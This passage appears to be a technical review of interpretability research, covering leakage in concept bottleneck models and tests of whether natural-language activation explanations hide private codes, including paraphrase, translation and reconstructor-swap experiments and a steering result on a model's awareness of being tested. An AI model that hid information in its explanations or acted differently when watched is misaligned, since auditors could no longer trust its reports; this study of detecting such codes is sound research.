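The last cause is a problem for people who want transparent models, because making the label predictor easier to read can make the concepts harder to read. Builders often make f a simple weighted sum so that a reader can see how much each concept counts. But if the label depends on combinations of concepts, a weighted sum can't compute it, so g combines them instead and stores the result in the scores. Using a weighted sum in such cases raised leakage in 7 of 9 kinds of model.

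### Four architectures and a misleading zero

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) computed both scores for four architectures on a made-up task in which the models sort pictures of robots into two types using twelve concepts about body parts. The robots have ten foot shapes, but the training pictures include only six, so the concept list has a known gap.

The standard CBM passes one value per concept to the label predictor. A concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes on a mixture of them. A probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors. An energy-based CBM (ECBM) learns one encoding of the image and uses it both to detect concepts and to predict the label.

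In a more direct test, also included in the table, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced some of a model's concept outputs with the model's own yes-or-no answers. This doesn't change any of the answers, so accuracy should drop only if the model was relying on something other than the answers.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Accuracy change with its own yes-or-no answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
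| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

The leakage scores come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little. The accuracy changes cover only the robots that the researchers intervened on.

ECBM's scores are near zero because it predicts the label from the image until someone corrects a concept. Its concept scores carry no extra information about the label because the prediction doesn't pass through them. So although these scores look like the best in the table, they don't show that the concepts explain the prediction. ECBM loses six points in the last column because supplying any concept value makes it switch to predicting from concepts.

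In the standard CBM, by contrast, the concept scores contain some extra information about the label, but replacing them with yes-or-no answers didn't worsen its performance, so its label predictor wasn't using that extra information. A leakage score measures what information the concept scores contain, not whether the prediction depends on them. A low leakage score is reassuring only if the label predictor has no other input.

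Parisini and colleagues also warn that a score computed on a CEM's concept probabilities can miss leakage, because the label predictor uses the vectors. When they strengthened concept supervision, leakage disappeared from the probabilities, but the vectors held more information about other concepts. A CEM's accuracy on the bird photographs stays essentially the same even with 90% of the concepts removed, which is evidence against the idea that the concepts explain its predictions.

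### Whether training ever imposed a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the training objective. Its label error term rewards any information that helps predict the label. Its concept error term rewards z, the part of the representation assigned to a concept, for making that concept predictable. Neither term penalises z for containing other information, so z could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective, provided the concept could be recovered from it.

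To measure this, they left some known properties of the images off the concept list and checked how much z revealed about them beyond what the listed concepts did. In one synthetic dataset, the label is an object's shape, and the unlisted properties include the floor and wall colours, which affect the label in this set-up, and the viewing angle, which doesn't. An ordinary classifier's representation removed 45.5% of the uncertainty about the colours and 42.7% of the uncertainty about the viewing angle. A CBM's removed 18.1% and 20.6%, so it had kept information that was useless for its task as well as information that helped. ECBM's removed 47.1% and 46.4%, about as much as the ordinary classifier's, even though its leakage scores in the robot test were near zero.

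These numbers support the argument about the objective better than they support the paper's title. A CBM kept less than half as much information about the colours as an unconstrained network did, so training did limit what it kept. But on the bird photographs, both models were at 3.8%. The argument is also weaker for hard models, because their label predictor receives only yes or no, whatever z contains.

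To remedy this, Almudévar and colleagues propose adding a third term to the objective, which penalises any information in z that can't be predicted from the concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, this pulls z towards one fixed value for "yes" and another for "no". At its strongest setting, the penalty removed all measured extra information on both synthetic datasets, but accuracy on the shape task fell from 100% to 30.1%. On the bird dataset, the extra information fell only from 3.8% to 2.4%, and accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. Almudévar and colleagues see the lost accuracy as showing how much of the original performance came from outside the concepts, rather than as a defect. That seems right for the shape task, where two other designs that restrict what reaches the label predictor also scored just under 30%. This is probably close to the accuracy that the listed concepts can support.

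### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage would make concept models too inaccurate to deploy. Concept lists for real tasks are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts will matter. If the label depends on something outside the list, a model without leakage can't predict it well.

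Espinosa Zarlenga therefore distinguishes a benign form of leakage. The representation should split into a part that corresponds to the concepts, which a person can edit, and a residual part R. Two conditions apply:

- **Sufficiency:** R holds all the information about the label that the concepts lack, or I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), where X is the input, C the true concepts and Y the label.
- **Localisation:** what each concept contributes to the label sits in the editable part for that concept, so that a correction takes effect and doesn't disturb anything else.

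Adding a training penalty for label errors made when every concept is set to its true value can encourage both sufficiency and localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that this penalty produces sufficiency under certain assumptions. Its effect on localisation is only conjectured, on the grounds that networks prefer simple solutions and a localised solution is simpler.

The main experiment uses 22 of the 112 bird attributes. One model has the 22 concept scores and 500 unnamed activations, which is about as leaky as a design can be. With the extra penalty, it reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM. It detected the concepts almost exactly as well and responded better to corrections. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five activations with the most weight for each species, while two independently trained CBMs that differed only in their random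 starting point shared 4.5. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when the concept list is incomplete, so the claim is that leakage needn't do harm if the model is suitably trained.

The experiment is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist, but weaker evidence about explanation. The accuracy gap means the two models labeled at least a quarter of the birds differently. The five largest weights can match while hundreds of smaller ones, all on unnamed activations, determine the labels in those cases.

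Espinosa Zarlenga's answer is that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This confuses explaining what makes a bird a particular species with explaining why the model predicted that species. A hard, independently trained CBM with 22 concepts does the first poorly but the second completely, since anyone could recompute its prediction from the 22 concept predictions. The leaky model predicts species much better, but its concepts only partly explain its predictions.

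So the dispute is largely about what the concepts are for. A radiologist who wants an accurate classifier that accepts corrections has reason to prefer the leaky model, especially if it keeps its unnamed part separate and visible. Someone who reads the concept list to learn why the model gave its answer needs to know how much of that answer depended on information the concepts don't name.

### Random words as a control

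All of these measurements need true concept values. Many newer image classifiers lack them because a language model writes the concepts as phrases, and CLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches an image, scores each image against those phrases. Parisini and colleagues expect these classifiers to leak like sequentially trained CBMs, since the scores can carry structure from CLIP's internal representation that has little to do with the phrases.

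A simple control is to replace the phrases with nonsense. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) did this to a classifier that adds descriptions written by GPT to the class names it gives to CLIP. The altered version, WaffleCLIP, uses random words and strings of characters instead, and it matched the original's accuracy. The descriptions read like reasons for the classification, but their meaning can't explain the classifier's accuracy if gibberish works as well. Meaningful text could still raise accuracy further when it named a broad category for the classes, particularly where class names were generic or ambiguous.

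WaffleCLIP doesn't quite test a bottleneck, because the class name stays in the prompt and CLIP can recognise a hen from the word "hen". In a strict CBM, the label predictor would receive only the scores for the phrases, but random words could still do well. Each score measures the image's representation along one direction. If that representation consists of d numbers, a weighted sum of the scores for d phrases with independent directions can compute anything that a weighted sum of the original numbers could, even if the phrases are gibberish. Random words are therefore most informative as a control when each prediction can use only a few phrases, since a few random directions would lose most of the information about the image.

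Skirzyński and colleagues provide a milder version of the comparison on the robot benchmark, using CBMs with CLIP-scored concepts from two vocabularies. Concepts written by a language model, the more meaningful vocabulary, gave 72.7% accuracy, slightly below the 74.2% from single words that CLIP had ranked. When the researchers replaced scores with the models' own yes-or-no answers, accuracy on the affected robots fell by 7.8 and 5.2 points. Some of that drop may come from the replacement itself, which pushes the scores in these models to unusually extreme values. But the standard CBM with human-style concepts lost no accuracy under the same test, which suggests that the models with automated concepts got part of their accuracy from the exact scores rather than from the answers a reader would see.

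## Testing whether free text carries a hidden code

There are no true concept values to compare free text with, so researchers who suspect that an NLA's explanations carry a hidden code need other tests. They can rewrite the explanation and reconstruct the activation from the new version, give the same text to a different reconstructor, or change the examples from which the NLA first learned to write. Such a code would be a form of leakage, and it could arise unintentionally.

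### How much a paragraph could hide

A rough calculation, not taken from a published source, shows how much more information free text could carry than the 112 bird attributes. As hard scores, the attributes carry at most 112 bits. Each token of free text comes from a vocabulary of about 150,000, so it can carry up to log₂(150,000), or 17.2 bits. An explanation of 150 tokens could therefore carry up to about 2,600 bits, roughly 23 times the maximum for the attributes.

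No fluent paragraph gets near this limit, because grammar and topic determine most of the words. But if the verbalizer had two equally good options at every fifth token, those 30 choices would carry 30 bits, enough to give each of a billion activations its own label. Reconstructing a vector takes more information than labelling it, and the verbalizer samples its words partly at random, which would make such a code less reliable. Still, neither the length nor the readability of an explanation rules out a code, since the useful information could be in choices like "big" versus "large".

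### Rewriting the explanation

If the information is in the choice of words and not in their meaning, a rewrite that keeps the meaning should destroy it. The test has four steps:

1. Reconstruct the activation from the original explanation and record the score.
2. Have another model rewrite the explanation without changing what it claims.
3. Give the rewrite to the same reconstructor.
4. Compare the two scores.

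Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran this test at several points in training. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops didn't grow during training. The French result is probably the most informative, since translation replaces most of the original wording except names and quotations. The researchers conclude that there is little evidence of a hidden code.

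Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially. One compressed the explanation into two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other. The drops may also have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that both rewrites delete information, so a lower score is expected. That seems enough to explain the drop for the summary, but less so for the coherence rewrite. Two contradictory claims can't both be true, so if deleting them makes the reconstruction worse, some of the lost information may have been in a false claim. The rewriter may also have deleted the true claim or removed other details, and the result doesn't show which happened.

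*Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports a more detailed version of the test on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test's score is a cosine similarity, rescaled so that mismatched explanations and activations average 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

| Change to the explanation | Score | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Masking function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 85% |
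| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffling the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Masking content words | 0.04 | 4% |

The paper concludes that the score depends on the gist of the explanation, because paraphrasing would have destroyed a code in the surface form. The paraphrase and synonym rows support this. The score's collapse in the last row, where content words are masked, is weaker evidence than it seems, because masking would also destroy a code made of those words.

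Denamganaï expected to find a code, because agents that train only with each other often settle on arbitrary conventions, and preregistered the prediction that an outsider's rewrite would do substantial damage. The experiment used 60 conversations and a released NLA for the same Qwen model. Denamganaï measured damage as the angle between the reconstructions from the original explanation and its rewrite, divided by the angle between the reconstructions from the original explanation and one from a different conversation. If the different conversation's explanation turned the reconstruction by 20 degrees and the rewrite turned it by one degree, the damage would be 5%.

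The prediction failed, as the median rewrite did 2.1% damage. When Denamganaï used each reconstruction to pick out the matching activation from 40 candidates, it succeeded 91.7% of the time both before and after rewriting. Shuffling the words did 15.2% damage, which Denamganaï takes as a sign that whatever convention the pair shares concerns word order. A simpler explanation is that shuffling also destroys the meaning of ordinary English and the reconstructor had never trained on scrambled sentences, which could cause the damage without any shared convention. The 15.2% isn't directly comparable to the shuffling figure in the table, which looks much worse, because the two scores measure different things. In both experiments, shuffling did far more harm than paraphrasing.

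Three details complicate this negative result. First, the median doesn't reflect the roughly 5% of rewrites that did more than 25% damage, even though a judge model had classed them as keeping the meaning. Nothing in their text reveals which ones they are. Second, authorship had a small effect. Denamganaï compared the outside rewrites with substitutions that the verbalizer had ranked as likely, matched for how much of the wording changed. The outside rewrites did more damage by 7.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.4, so the reconstructor seems to work slightly better with the verbalizer's own vocabulary. Third, the outside rewriter was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a close relative of the verbalizer's base model, so any habits of phrasing that Qwen models share from pretraining could have survived the rewrite. A human rewriter, or a model from another family, would make the test stricter.

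### Swapping the reconstructor

Paraphrasing can't disrupt a code that uses the meaning of words. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "market" for every story set in a forest and "forest" for every story set in a market. A reconstructor trained with it would learn the swap and lose no information. Paraphrasing "Mia is at the market" or translating it into French would keep the wrong location, so the reconstructor could still decode it. To detect this kind of code, researchers have to give the explanation to a reconstructor that never learned the swap.

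*Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes such a test in a toy world where the truth is always known. Each story follows a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, each drawn from a list of 8 to 20 words. A small language model is trained on 120,000 of these stories. The activation is taken after the name, place and object have appeared but before the activity and ending, so it can't contain those last two. A toy NLA is then trained to describe such activations, first on correct descriptions of whole stories and then for reconstruction.

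For a story about Mia in a forest with a compass, the explanation described her in a market with a mirror and predicted that she would paint and discover a shell. The reconstruction from this explanation scored 0.94. Replacing "Mia" with another name lowered the score by only 0.01, and replacing "shell" made no difference. Replacing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered it by 0.10, 0.11 and 0.14 respectively. So the reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on "Mia", which was correct. The dependence on "paint" is the oddest, because the activation held no information about what Mia would do next.

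This is probably because the template makes the verbalizer fill positions even when it has little to put in them. If the verbalizer happens to write "paint" slightly more often for one group of activations than for another, the reconstructor can learn the association, and the reward then strengthens it. The word comes to represent something other than paint that the activation does contain.

These private codes appeared in all five runs of standard training, three on the stories and two on a similar marketplace scenario. Those runs had average scores between 0.71 and 0.86, and would look successful to anyone who saw only the scores. With the original reconstructor, the reconstruction depended on 53% to 89% of the claims in the coded positions. With an independent reconstructor, which had seen none of the pair's explanations, the figure fell to between 8% and 23%.

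The reconstruction still depended on the true claims with the independent reconstructor. That dependence should also have disappeared if this reconstructor were simply worse at its job. Phrasing doesn't explain the result either, because another independent reconstructor, trained on sentences with different frames and a different order, gave the same pattern to within about 0.05. Its training text shared only the vocabulary for names, places and so on with the explanations.

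This is strong evidence that the usual kind of training can produce private codes, but much weaker evidence about how often it does so in large NLAs. The toy explanations are single sentences built from short word lists, and their rigid template may encourage codes because it requires an activity even when the activation doesn't contain one. A verbalizer that writes freely can leave the activity out. The same paper reports a similar result in Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, where the reconstruction depended on 48% of the words that the verbalizer claimed were in the text, but only 6% of those words were there. In the released Qwen NLA, however, the paper reports that the reconstruction depends on very few of the specific claims, true or false, and that the specific facts seem to be mostly missing from the activation. Codes also did not appear in the toy runs where the target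 model had itself been trained to keep the story's facts readable.

### Changing what the warm start teaches

The toy NLAs began with correct descriptions and drifted into false ones. In 2026 researchers tested the reverse on Qwen2.5-7B. They put irrelevant or false material into the warm start and checked whether training for reconstruction removed it. They used Anthropic's released code with a fifth of the usual documents and capped explanations at 150 tokens. With an ordinary warm start, this setup reached an FVE of 0.70, slightly below the released version's 0.75.

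In the simplest experiment, the researchers ended every one of Claude's summaries with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer ended every explanation with the same sentence. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. The researchers' explanation is that a sentence that never varies can't help distinguish activations, and it takes up tokens that could.

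A fixed sentence at the end is easy to drop, so they next asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. For example, one summary compared the momentum of a list of retailers to the city's merchant networks. These references disappeared almost as quickly as the fixed sentence had. Carthage appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 in 1,000 still mentioned Carthage, but without expressing affection for it, and one of those seems to refer to Carthage College.

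These results suggest that if the warm start introduces opinions from Claude's summaries that have nothing to do with the activation, training will probably remove them. But training only presses against text that wastes space, so it may not remove other biases. Claude's habit of writing about what a model expects, for instance, adds hardly any tokens, so training would put little pressure on it.

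False statements can also carry useful information. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude to work out what a model would need to know about each snippet, then write related but false statements instead. One snippet advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art. Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages and invented a list of materials. But it quoted the snippet's last word correctly, as it almost always did even when told to make everything false.

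After training, the researchers ran the NLAs on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims and scored how well each claim fitted the text, with partial credit. They call a fitting claim "plausible" rather than "true" because they could not check it against the model's computation. The table includes two side experiments. In one, the warm start contained only the final paragraph of each summary, and in the other, it contained only the last 64 tokens of the snippet.

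| Warm start | FVE after all training | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims after all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |
| Final paragraph only | 0.67 | – | – |
| Last 64 tokens of the snippet | 0.67 | – | – |

The NLA with the false start therefore reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training gave it only slightly more plausible claims than the almost none it started with. In the ordinary NLA, training removed nearly two thirds of the initial plausible claims.

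It isn't clear how general that decline is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat during the training of their Claude NLAs. Working with models from the Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that training with the standard recipe adds more and more unsupported details to explanations, but also makes them more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. So the decline on Qwen is probably not specific to one small dataset, though it may be milder in larger models.

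### Why false explanations reconstruct well

The researchers suggest two explanations for the false start's high FVE. One is that a few true details, above all the correct final word, account for most of it. The other is that the false claims relate to the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn.

There is good evidence that the explanations contain some truth. An NLA that wrote only a final paragraph, the part that describes the last token, reached 0.67 after 540 steps. In a separate experiment on an NLA for Gemma 3 12B, deleting the final paragraph harmed the reconstruction far more than deleting the other two together. The NLA that started from quotations also supports this. It mostly invented passages that resembled the original in topic or tone, and they tended to end on the right word. For a text of paleo diet recipes that broke off at "macaron", it wrote a rambling passage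 about low-carbohydrate food that also ended in "macaron".

But the final word can't explain all of the reconstruction. Claude's false summaries nearly always contained that word, yet a reconstructor trained on them reached an FVE of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one trained on honest summaries, so the difference came from elsewhere in the text. Later training closed most of the gap, even though at most 0.7% of the claims were plausible.

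One test snippet suggests how an explanation can be useful even when most of its claims are false. The snippet recommended following a squat machine with resistance from a partner, and broke off at "manual exer". The NLA with the false start described a nonexistent book about rehabilitation exercise, with invented quotations about home equipment, and gave the last fragment as "exer". A judge would mark most of these claims as false, but a reader would still learn the right topic, roughly the right setting and exactly where the text stops. The 99.3% is a share of claims, so the share of useful information that is wrong may be much lower.

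So both explanations are probably right, and they overlap, because a correct word inside a false claim belongs to both. The final word seems to account for a large part of the score, and false but thematically consistent wording for much of the rest. The researchers also raise the possibility that Claude's false statements carry statistical traces of the original text that no reader could see. They compare this to subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up another model's favourite animal from lists of numbers that the other model wrote. A rewriting test on this NLA would help show whether such traces exist, because they depend on the exact wording and should disappear in a paraphrase, while a wrong statement on the right topic should survive.

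### What surviving a paraphrase excludes

Most of the apparent conflict between these experiments goes away once each test is matched to the kinds of code it can detect. The rewriting tests found almost no code, the toy NLAs developed one in every run, and the NLA with the false start scored well even though its text contained almost nothing accurate.

An explanation that still works after a paraphrase doesn't depend much on its choice of synonyms, its punctuation or the exact arrangement of its sentences. If it also works in French, it can't depend much on English spelling or idiom. For the NLAs that researchers have tested, this means the real content of a typical explanation isn't hidden in details no reader would think to look at, which was the most worrying possibility raised by the capacity calculation. The tests don't rule this out for every explanation, because 5% of the rewrites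 did serious damage.

Paraphrasing preserves the stated meaning of a text, including any part that is false, such as "market" for "forest" or the Portuguese fishing villages. The villages may be enough to place the activation among texts about crafts, and, as Šekrst and Geld argue, the reconstructor only needs to identify the activation. A high score after paraphrasing is therefore evidence that the text's meaning matters to the reconstruction, but not that the text is true.

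Swapping the reconstructor catches some problems that paraphrasing misses. It should expose an arbitrary exchange such as "market" for "forest", because a new reconstructor is unlikely to make the same exchange. It is less likely to expose an error that stays on topic. Any reconstructor built from a language model will probably treat two Korean dynasties as similar, so an explanation that names the wrong dynasty could score well with every such reconstructor.

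The swap also depends on what the new reconstructor was trained on. In the toy world it could be trained on correct descriptions, but nobody has correct descriptions of a real activation. The natural substitute would be the warm-start summaries, but the new reconstructor would then also learn any regular errors in them. The false-start experiment gives a rough idea of the size of this problem. The reconstructor that reached 0.33 had trained only on Claude's false summaries, and not yet with the verbalizer. Part of that score came from correctly quoted final words. The rest would have come from a code that was not private to the pair, since any reconstructor trained on the same summaries could have learned it.

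## Measuring how much of the activation the text accounts for

An explanation can be entirely true and free of hidden code but still leave out most of what the activation contains, as "The text is in English" often does. FVE measures how much of the vector an explanation recovers, which can be very different from how much of the vector's effect on the model's output it preserves.

Suppose an activation consists of ten independent yes-or-no values, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the model answers "odd" or "even" according to how many are yes. An explanation that states nine of the ten values recovers 90% of the variance, for an FVE of 0.9. But the model's answer also depends on the tenth value, so someone who had only the explanation could predict the answer no better than chance.

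### A completeness score for concepts

The odd-or-even example is adapted from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, who use it to motivate a score based on the output. In their setting, each concept is a direction in the activation space of an ordinary classifier, and its score is how far an activation lies along that direction, with low values set to zero. A function g translates the concept scores back into an activation, and the classifier's own later layers turn that activation into a label. The completeness of a set of concepts is

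completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

where A_concepts is the accuracy with the best possible g, A_model is the accuracy of the unaltered classifier, and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means that the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means that they support the classifier's full accuracy. The function g does the same job as an NLA's reconstructor, but this score judges it by the label that comes out at the end, and the distance between the vectors doesn't matter.

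Yeh and colleagues look for the best g by training a small network with 500 hidden units. They keep the classifier's later layers fixed so that the score reflects the model under study, because a new classifier trained on the concept scores might reach the same labels in a different way.

One experiment used a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four concepts found in the network had a completeness of 0.97. Chance accuracy is 50%, so the concepts alone gave an accuracy of about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4, or 89%. Two of the concepts responded mostly to negative phrases, and the other two mostly to positive ones.

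However, the formula compares predictions with the correct labels, not with the classifier's own predictions. Two systems that are 90% and 89% accurate can disagree on up to 21% of the reviews if they make their mistakes on different ones. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) later described the main term of the score as measuring whether the concepts are sufficient for decoding the model's prediction. Measuring that would be more useful for explaining the model.

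A high completeness score also doesn't show that the concepts mean anything to a person. Yeh and colleagues point out that if a complete set of concepts makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on something hard to explain. The concept scores are also continuous, so they can leak information as a concept bottleneck model's scores can.

### What an FVE of 0.75 means

The baseline in FVE, the error of always predicting the mean activation, is easy to compute for activations of length one:

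average of ‖h − h̄‖² = average of ‖h‖² − ‖h̄‖² = 1 − ‖h̄‖²

If activations pointed in every direction equally often, their mean would be zero and the baseline error would be 1. Activations usually share a substantial component, so their mean is not zero and the baseline error is below 1.

Suppose the squared length of the mean is 0.5. This is an assumption for illustration, and the true value differs between models and layers. The baseline error is then also 0.5, and an FVE of 0.75 means an average error of 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. When the reconstruction also has length one, the squared distance and the cosine similarity are related by

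‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 × cosine

so an error of 0.125 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.94. The table gives other values under the same assumption.

| Cosine | Squared error | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.59 | −0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.94 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a system that ignores the explanation and always returns the unit vector in the direction of the mean. It has a cosine of 0.71 without using any information about the activation. (Its FVE is slightly negative because the baseline may use the shorter, unscaled mean.) A cosine of 0.8 would be an FVE of only 0.2 here. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* therefore rescales its cosines against a chance level.

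A reconstruction can have a cosine of 0.94 with the activation and still miss a lot. The angle between them is about 20 degrees, and the part of the activation at right angles to the reconstruction has a length of 0.35, about a third of the whole. Suppose some property of the conversation shifts the activation by 0.1 in its own direction. Losing that shift would add 0.01 to the squared error, or 2% of the variance. A squared error of 0.125 could come from losing twelve independent shifts of that size.

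Steering experiments suggest that shifts of that size can affect what a model does, even though they account for a small fraction of the variance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 with vectors a tenth as long as a typical activation in the middle of the network. On three alignment tests, steering away from the idea of being tested made the model less likely to write that it was being tested. The comparison with a single activation is loose because the researchers added the vectors at every layer.

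FVE also depends on which activations the researchers evaluate. Suppose half come from chats and half from web pages, and the difference between the two groups accounts for 30% of the variance. A one-word explanation, "chat" or "web", would then reach an FVE of 0.30. The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was scored on such a mixture, so part of its 0.752 may come from distinguishing chats from web pages. The most recent words of the input may account for much more. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text, without any explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on documents it had not seen in training.

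For these reasons, FVE is most useful for comparing versions of one NLA on the same activations. Comparing FVE between models can mislead. Of the three Claude NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout training but did best on four of five tests of whether the explanations contained known information. This result is hard to interpret because the models themselves differ, but it does not support ranking explanations of different models by FVE.

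### True information that earns nothing

FVE can also underrate an explanation. Lek and colleagues prove that squared error can miss some of what an explanation conveys, even if the reconstructor is perfect.

An explanation z rarely picks out a single activation. It is compatible with a range of them, some more likely than others. Let H be an activation drawn from that range, and let μ be the mean of the range. The reconstructor has to commit to one vector u of length one. Its expected error is

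average of ‖H − u‖² = 1 + 1 − 2 u·μ

where u·μ is the dot product, which is largest when u points in the same direction as μ. The best choice is therefore u = μ/‖μ‖, and the smallest achievable error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

The mean is the only property of the range that affects this result. If an explanation rules out half of the possible activations but leaves the mean unchanged, the best achievable error and the reward also stay the same.

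Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that is equally likely to point east, west, north or south. The explanation "horizontal" rules out north and south, but east and west cancel, so the mean is still zero. The last two rows of the table are added for comparison.

| Explanation | Directions left | Mean | Smallest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | East, west | (0, 0) | 2 |
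| "East or north" | East, north | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| "East" | East | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "east or north" are equally informative, since each rules out two of four equally likely options. But one lowers the error by more than two thirds, while the other doesn't lower it at all.

Something similar could happen with real text. Suppose strongly positive and strongly negative film reviews shift an activation by equal amounts in opposite directions, and lukewarm reviews leave it in the middle. The statement "the reviewer has a strong opinion" would be true and useful to a reader, but it would not change the mean activation, so it would score zero. A verbalizer that can tell whether the opinion is positive or negative would score higher by including that. This limitation therefore matters most when the verbalizer can identify only part of the relevant information, or when describing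 the rest would exceed its word limit.

The proof doesn't show how much true information real NLAs lose in this way. Exact cancellation across thousands of dimensions would be a coincidence. A more common problem is probably information that does move the mean, but by too little to justify the extra words. Bazzani and Mossing found signs of this when they tracked several abilities over 500 training iterations. Two of these were mentioning a plausible method for a maths problem the model had to answer immediately, and revealing the period in which a passage of old prose was written. Both improved quickly at first and then declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may have replaced this information with details that help reconstruction more but are less useful to an auditor.

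Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal, Flow-NLA, which can reward a statement like "horizontal". With the usual signal, a low FVE doesn't show that a text is uninformative.

### Recovering what the model does

To measure recovery of behaviour directly, one can replace the original activation with the reconstructed one, run the remaining layers, and compare the model's next-token predictions with its original ones. The comparison usually uses KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical.

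EleutherAI tested written descriptions of SAE directions by trying to rebuild activations from them. An SAE has an encoder, which works out which directions are active and how strongly, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them. EleutherAI replaced the encoder with a language model that reads each direction's description and the input text, then predicts whether the direction is active. If the descriptions were complete and accurate, the target model would behave almost as before when given the rebuilt activations. In preliminary experiments, replacing the whole encoder almost completely destroyed the target model's performance.

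To find out why, they split the task into parts. The target model was Gemma 2 9B, with an SAE that has about 131,000 directions, around 50 of them active at any moment. Llama 3.1 8B made the predictions.

- **Finding the active directions.** Llama identified 42% of them with the better of two sets of descriptions. A version of Llama with 70 billion parameters identified 44%. Telling the smaller model how well each description had done in earlier tests raised the figure to 58%.
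- **Rejecting the inactive ones.** About 90% of these judgements were correct. But 10% of 131,000 is about 13,000 false alarms, compared with some 21 correct detections. The researchers estimate that accuracy would have to be at least 99.9%.
- **Predicting the strength.** Even when Llama was told that a direction was active, its estimate of how active had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the true value.

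In earlier work, EleutherAI found that the individual descriptions could separate texts that activate a direction from texts that don't with a balanced accuracy of 76%. But even if each description is fairly good, the errors add up across 131,000 directions, and testing one description at a time doesn't reveal this.

The experiment is stricter than an NLA's reconstruction test because, in the main runs, Llama wasn't trained together with whatever wrote the descriptions, so it could only use their ordinary meaning. The task is also harder, because each description has to cover every text in which a direction might be active, while an NLA's explanation has to cover only one activation. The failure therefore doesn't show that NLA explanations would fail as badly, but it does show that a set of reasonable descriptions can fall far short of explaining what a layer does.

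Some of the lost performance was also due to the SAE, which doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly even with its own encoder. EleutherAI cites a result that inserting an SAE with 16 million directions into GPT-4 hurt predictions as much as cutting the model's training compute by 90%. The directions also differ greatly in importance. Keeping only the most active 20% or so gave a divergence of the same order of magnitude as keeping all of them, but missing a few of the strongest could ruin the predictions.

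### A closer vector with worse behaviour

A better reconstruction doesn't always mean better recovery of behaviour, so FVE isn't always a fair substitute for running the model. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample. The paper compares the two objectives directly, though in a system without a text bottleneck.

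Researchers gave two models descriptions of moral conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong. In one version of the prompt, the user added, "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." They then held the response fixed and measured how the added sentence changed the model's prediction at each token of that response.

Next they trained a small network, the edit module, to imitate the change. It reads each activation at a layer near the middle of the model and adds a vector to it. The aim is to make a model that has seen one version of the prompt behave as if it had seen the other. Im and colleagues trained the module in two ways. One rewarded it for matching the activations that the other prompt would have produced at that layer, and the other for matching the final predictions. They scored both on

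recovery = 1 − (KL divergence after the edit) / (KL divergence with no edit)

so a module that does nothing scores 0, and a negative score means that the edit moved the predictions further from the target.

| Model | Trained to match activations | Trained to match predictions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 47.8% |
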